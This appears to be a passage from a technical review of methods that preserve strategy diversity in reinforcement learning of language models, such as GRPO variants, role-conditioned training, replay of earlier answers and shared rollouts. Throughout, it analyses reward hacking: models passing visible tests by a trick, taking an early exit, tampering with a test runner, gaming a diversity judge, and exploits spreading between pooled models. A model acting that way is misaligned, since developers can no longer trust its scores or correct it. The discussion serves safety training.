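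The division applies to failures too. If the four failures share an approach, each gets −¼ instead of −1. The more rollouts use a harmful strategy that the grader rejects, the weaker the penalty each one would therefore receive. A safety trainer could avoid this by dividing only the positive advantages.

The method also stops working when all eight rollouts pass, because dividing advantages of zero leaves them at zero. Inverse probability scaling can still favour a rare strategy in such a group, because it changes the rewards before computing advantages.

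Hu and colleagues measured pass@k on mathematics, physics and medical problems, and averaged it over all k up to a limit. On AIME problems with a limit of 64, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary GRPO and 0.160 after training with their method. On medical cases their method barely beat GRPO, scoring 0.564 against 0.560. On the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, their method no longer beat the model before training when the limit rose to 256.

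They also measured the variety of strategies directly. For 20 hard AIME problems, they collected solutions written by people, merged those that used the same idea, and counted how many of the ideas appeared in 32 answers from the model. The trained model matched the untrained one on 16 problems and found more ideas on the other four. On one geometry problem, it found all five ideas, while the untrained model found two. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with GRPO, so it shows that variety survived training but not how much ordinary training would have reduced it.

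Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge requires extra compute and makes mistakes. A policy might also learn to describe the same method in ways that the judge classifies as different methods, since each apparent difference increases the reinforcement.

### Assigning different answers to different roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), which gives one model several numbered roles. A line in the system prompt, such as "You are role 3", sets the model's role. Six roles each answer the same request, and each answer earns a reward for quality plus a bonus for differing from the others.

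Each answer's bonus depends on its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five answers. Two identical answers therefore earn no bonus, however much they differ from the rest. Using the average distance instead would let one strange answer raise the bonus for five similar ones.

An answer qualifies for the bonus only if its quality score reaches a threshold based on the scores of five answers from the starting model. The threshold is the lowest of those scores plus a fraction of the gap between their average and the highest. If the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 3, so an answer can qualify with a score below the starting model's average of 4. Separate penalties discourage switching language or padding the text, both of which would increase the measured distance.

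When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades after training, compared with 18 before. The full text of *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that a measure of variety in meaning rose by 155.5% across the open-ended tests, while accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose by 10.3 percentage points. The abstract on the ICML conference website instead reports gains of 29.1% in variety and 22.4% in capability, using five general benchmarks.

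Developers can leave out the role line to get the model's ordinary behaviour, so MoDA might allow broad exploration without making every user's answer unpredictable. Safety testers could also inspect the model's behaviour under each role. But a harmful strategy that appeared only under role 4 would still be in the released model, and anyone able to write the system prompt could select that role. In code, distance in meaning is also a poor measure of how much strategies differ, because two programs with different comments may use the same trick.

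### Replaying earlier successes

A strategy that has dropped out of the samples rarely returns without help from outside the current policy. Li and colleagues simulated training without such help, with 300 possible answers and two groups of correct ones. In 832 of 900 runs, one of the correct groups fell below an average of one sample per batch of rollouts. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates.

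Their remedy, Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), starts before reinforcement learning. It samples 128 answers to each training problem from the base model, keeps the correct ones and stores up to three that differ most from one another. During training, it compares each stored answer's probability under the current policy with its probability under the base model. If b is the average drop in log probability per token, replay has the weight

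$$g = \max(0,\; 1 - e^{-b})$$

An answer that has not become less likely has a weight of zero. When b is 0.1, the weight is about 10%. The training step then teaches the model to imitate the stored answer, with the most emphasis on the tokens that have lost the most probability.

On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 41.2% accuracy with TAR and 37.9% with GRPO. Its pass@8 was 61.1% with TAR and 60.2% with GRPO. About half the accuracy gain came from a test with only 40 problems. The 0.5-billion-parameter model barely improved, with 24.9% accuracy under TAR and 24.8% under GRPO. The larger model's answers also lost less variety under TAR. The share of distinct equations in eight answers fell from 0.48 to 0.43, compared with a fall to 0.40 under GRPO.

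Without the weighting, imitating all the stored answers all the time preserved slightly more variety than TAR in the larger model, but accuracy was only 37.6%, no better than GRPO's. Li and colleagues counted a correct solution as forgotten if it was at least ten times less likely under the trained policy than under the base model. By this measure, TAR forgot at most 4% of correct solutions, including on problems it had never trained on.

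Replay can protect only the strategies stored in its memory. If the base model uses a correct strategy in 1% of its answers, 128 samples have a 72% chance of including it. If the model uses the strategy in 0.1% of its answers, the chance is only 12%. The strategy must also appear in one of the three answers that TAR keeps.

The same mechanism can undo a safety correction. Suppose the memory for the median task contains the visible-tests trick, because the original grader accepted it. The developer adds hidden tests, and training begins to make the trick less likely. That drop activates replay, so TAR would make the trick more likely again. To prevent this, the developer has to run the new tests on the memory as well and delete whatever fails.

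### Demonstrations and other models' rollouts

Demonstrations can supply strategies that neither the current policy nor its base model would produce. A developer can train the model to imitate them before reinforcement learning, or add them to a group of rollouts so that the algorithm scores them alongside the model's own attempts. LUFFY, a 2025 method, takes the second approach and strengthens the updates on demonstrated tokens to which the policy assigns low probability.

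Demonstrations from a person or a stronger model can be hard to learn from because the learner would hardly ever produce such text. Li and colleagues found that a small model gave expert solutions much lower probability than its own, and argue that this can make expert solutions weaker training signals. When they tested LUFFY, they gave it the base model's own solutions, so their results do not show how well it works with outside demonstrations. The experiments with password-locked models are better evidence for demonstrations, since a few good examples often restored an ability that the models no longer displayed. Demonstrations still help only with strategies that someone already knows.

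Another model can write the opening of an answer for the model in training to continue. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) reports that this beat plain GRPO in most settings, even when the openings gave little help or were sometimes misleading. An opening that starts on method B can make a collapsed policy attempt it, so the grader can score the attempt. But if training updates the model only on the continuation, the model may get better at method B without becoming more likely to choose it.

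Developers who train several models can let them share whole rollouts. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests, pooling two models' answers covered more solutions than either model alone, which suggests that different models can learn from each other. However, the policy gradient assumes that the policy being trained generated its own samples. To correct for this, an algorithm can weight each rollout by its probability under the learner divided by its probability under the model that generated it. But if the learner gives each token of a 200-token answer 90% of the probability that the other model did, the weight is less than one in a billion, and the rollout barely affects the update. Without the correction, the rollout counts fully, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the learner's expected reward.

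*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of sharing experience between two small Qwen models. When the models pooled all their rollouts, the mismatch between them hurt results, and the paper gives a simple example where pooling pushes the policy the wrong way. Sharing only information about average rewards was stable but put the weaker model at a disadvantage. Sharing successes, so that one model could learn from a problem the other had solved, gave the best average result. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains from sharing rollouts in both directions, with four corrections for differences in ability and style.

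*Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) proposes a narrower exchange, called GRAFT. When every rollout in a model's group fails, GRAFT replaces the group with another model's rollouts for the same problem. It keeps the advantages computed in the other model's group, so the two models' rewards never mix. Reusing rollouts from finished training runs, without training the models together, raised scores by 1.8 points on average.

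GRAFT replaces rollouts only when a model fails, but a collapsed policy may be succeeding. A model that always passes the median task with method A would never trigger a replacement, so it would never receive another model's method B. A developer who wants variety would have to exchange rollouts on solved problems too. Exchanging rollouts also spreads exploits. In the ICML study of capability-seeking training, student models learned exploits by imitating a teacher. If one model in a pool finds the early exit and the grader accepts it, the others can learn it without discovering it themselves.

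### Judging success by the strategies found

A safety trainer using any of these methods needs to know which strategies the policy still uses and which of them the grader rewards. The results for the entropy bonus and for GRPO with one update per batch show why an entropy curve can't provide this information. The trainer can get it by listing the strategies that appear in rollouts throughout the run and counting how often each one is used.

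Researchers have tested this kind of tracking on ordinary problems. Hu and colleagues used a judge model throughout training in three subjects and checked a sample of results against human solutions, while d'Aliberti and colleagues used a program to do the classification. Neither test covered harmful strategies, which would require different instructions for the judge. Hu and colleagues told their judge to ignore differences in sub-steps and implementation. That is sensible for algebra, but a program that sorts the list correctly and also tampers with the test runner differs from method A only in a sub-step, so the judge would ignore the tampering if it followed those instructions.

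Simple behavioural counts can help between full reviews. In four other versions of the search agent, Verma found that the number of search turns per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a copy of the model when the count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. This threshold is based only on those runs, and the count would not reveal a change of strategy that takes the same number of turns.

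After correcting a reward, the trainer should draw new rollouts instead of waiting for the score to recover. Regrading old rollouts shows which known strategies the new grader still accepts, but the policy may have moved to a strategy it rarely used when it generated them. *Active Attacks* partly tests this step, because its attack generator had to search again whenever retraining the target model made the prompts it used most fail. However, the paper varied attacks on a model, not the model's own strategies after a change to its reward.

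Narrowing the policy should come last, once people have judged the alternatives. The trainer then has to lower the reward for the rejected strategies or have the model imitate only rollouts that reviewers have accepted. Switching off the exploration method is not enough, because ordinary GRPO would then either keep the existing mix of passing strategies or favour the most common one, whether or not anyone approved of it. *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* proposes a version of the imitation approach but offers no experiment to support it. MoDA's tests with and without role prompts show that one model can offer both broad and ordinary behaviour, but they did not measure whether harmful strategies had disappeared from either.
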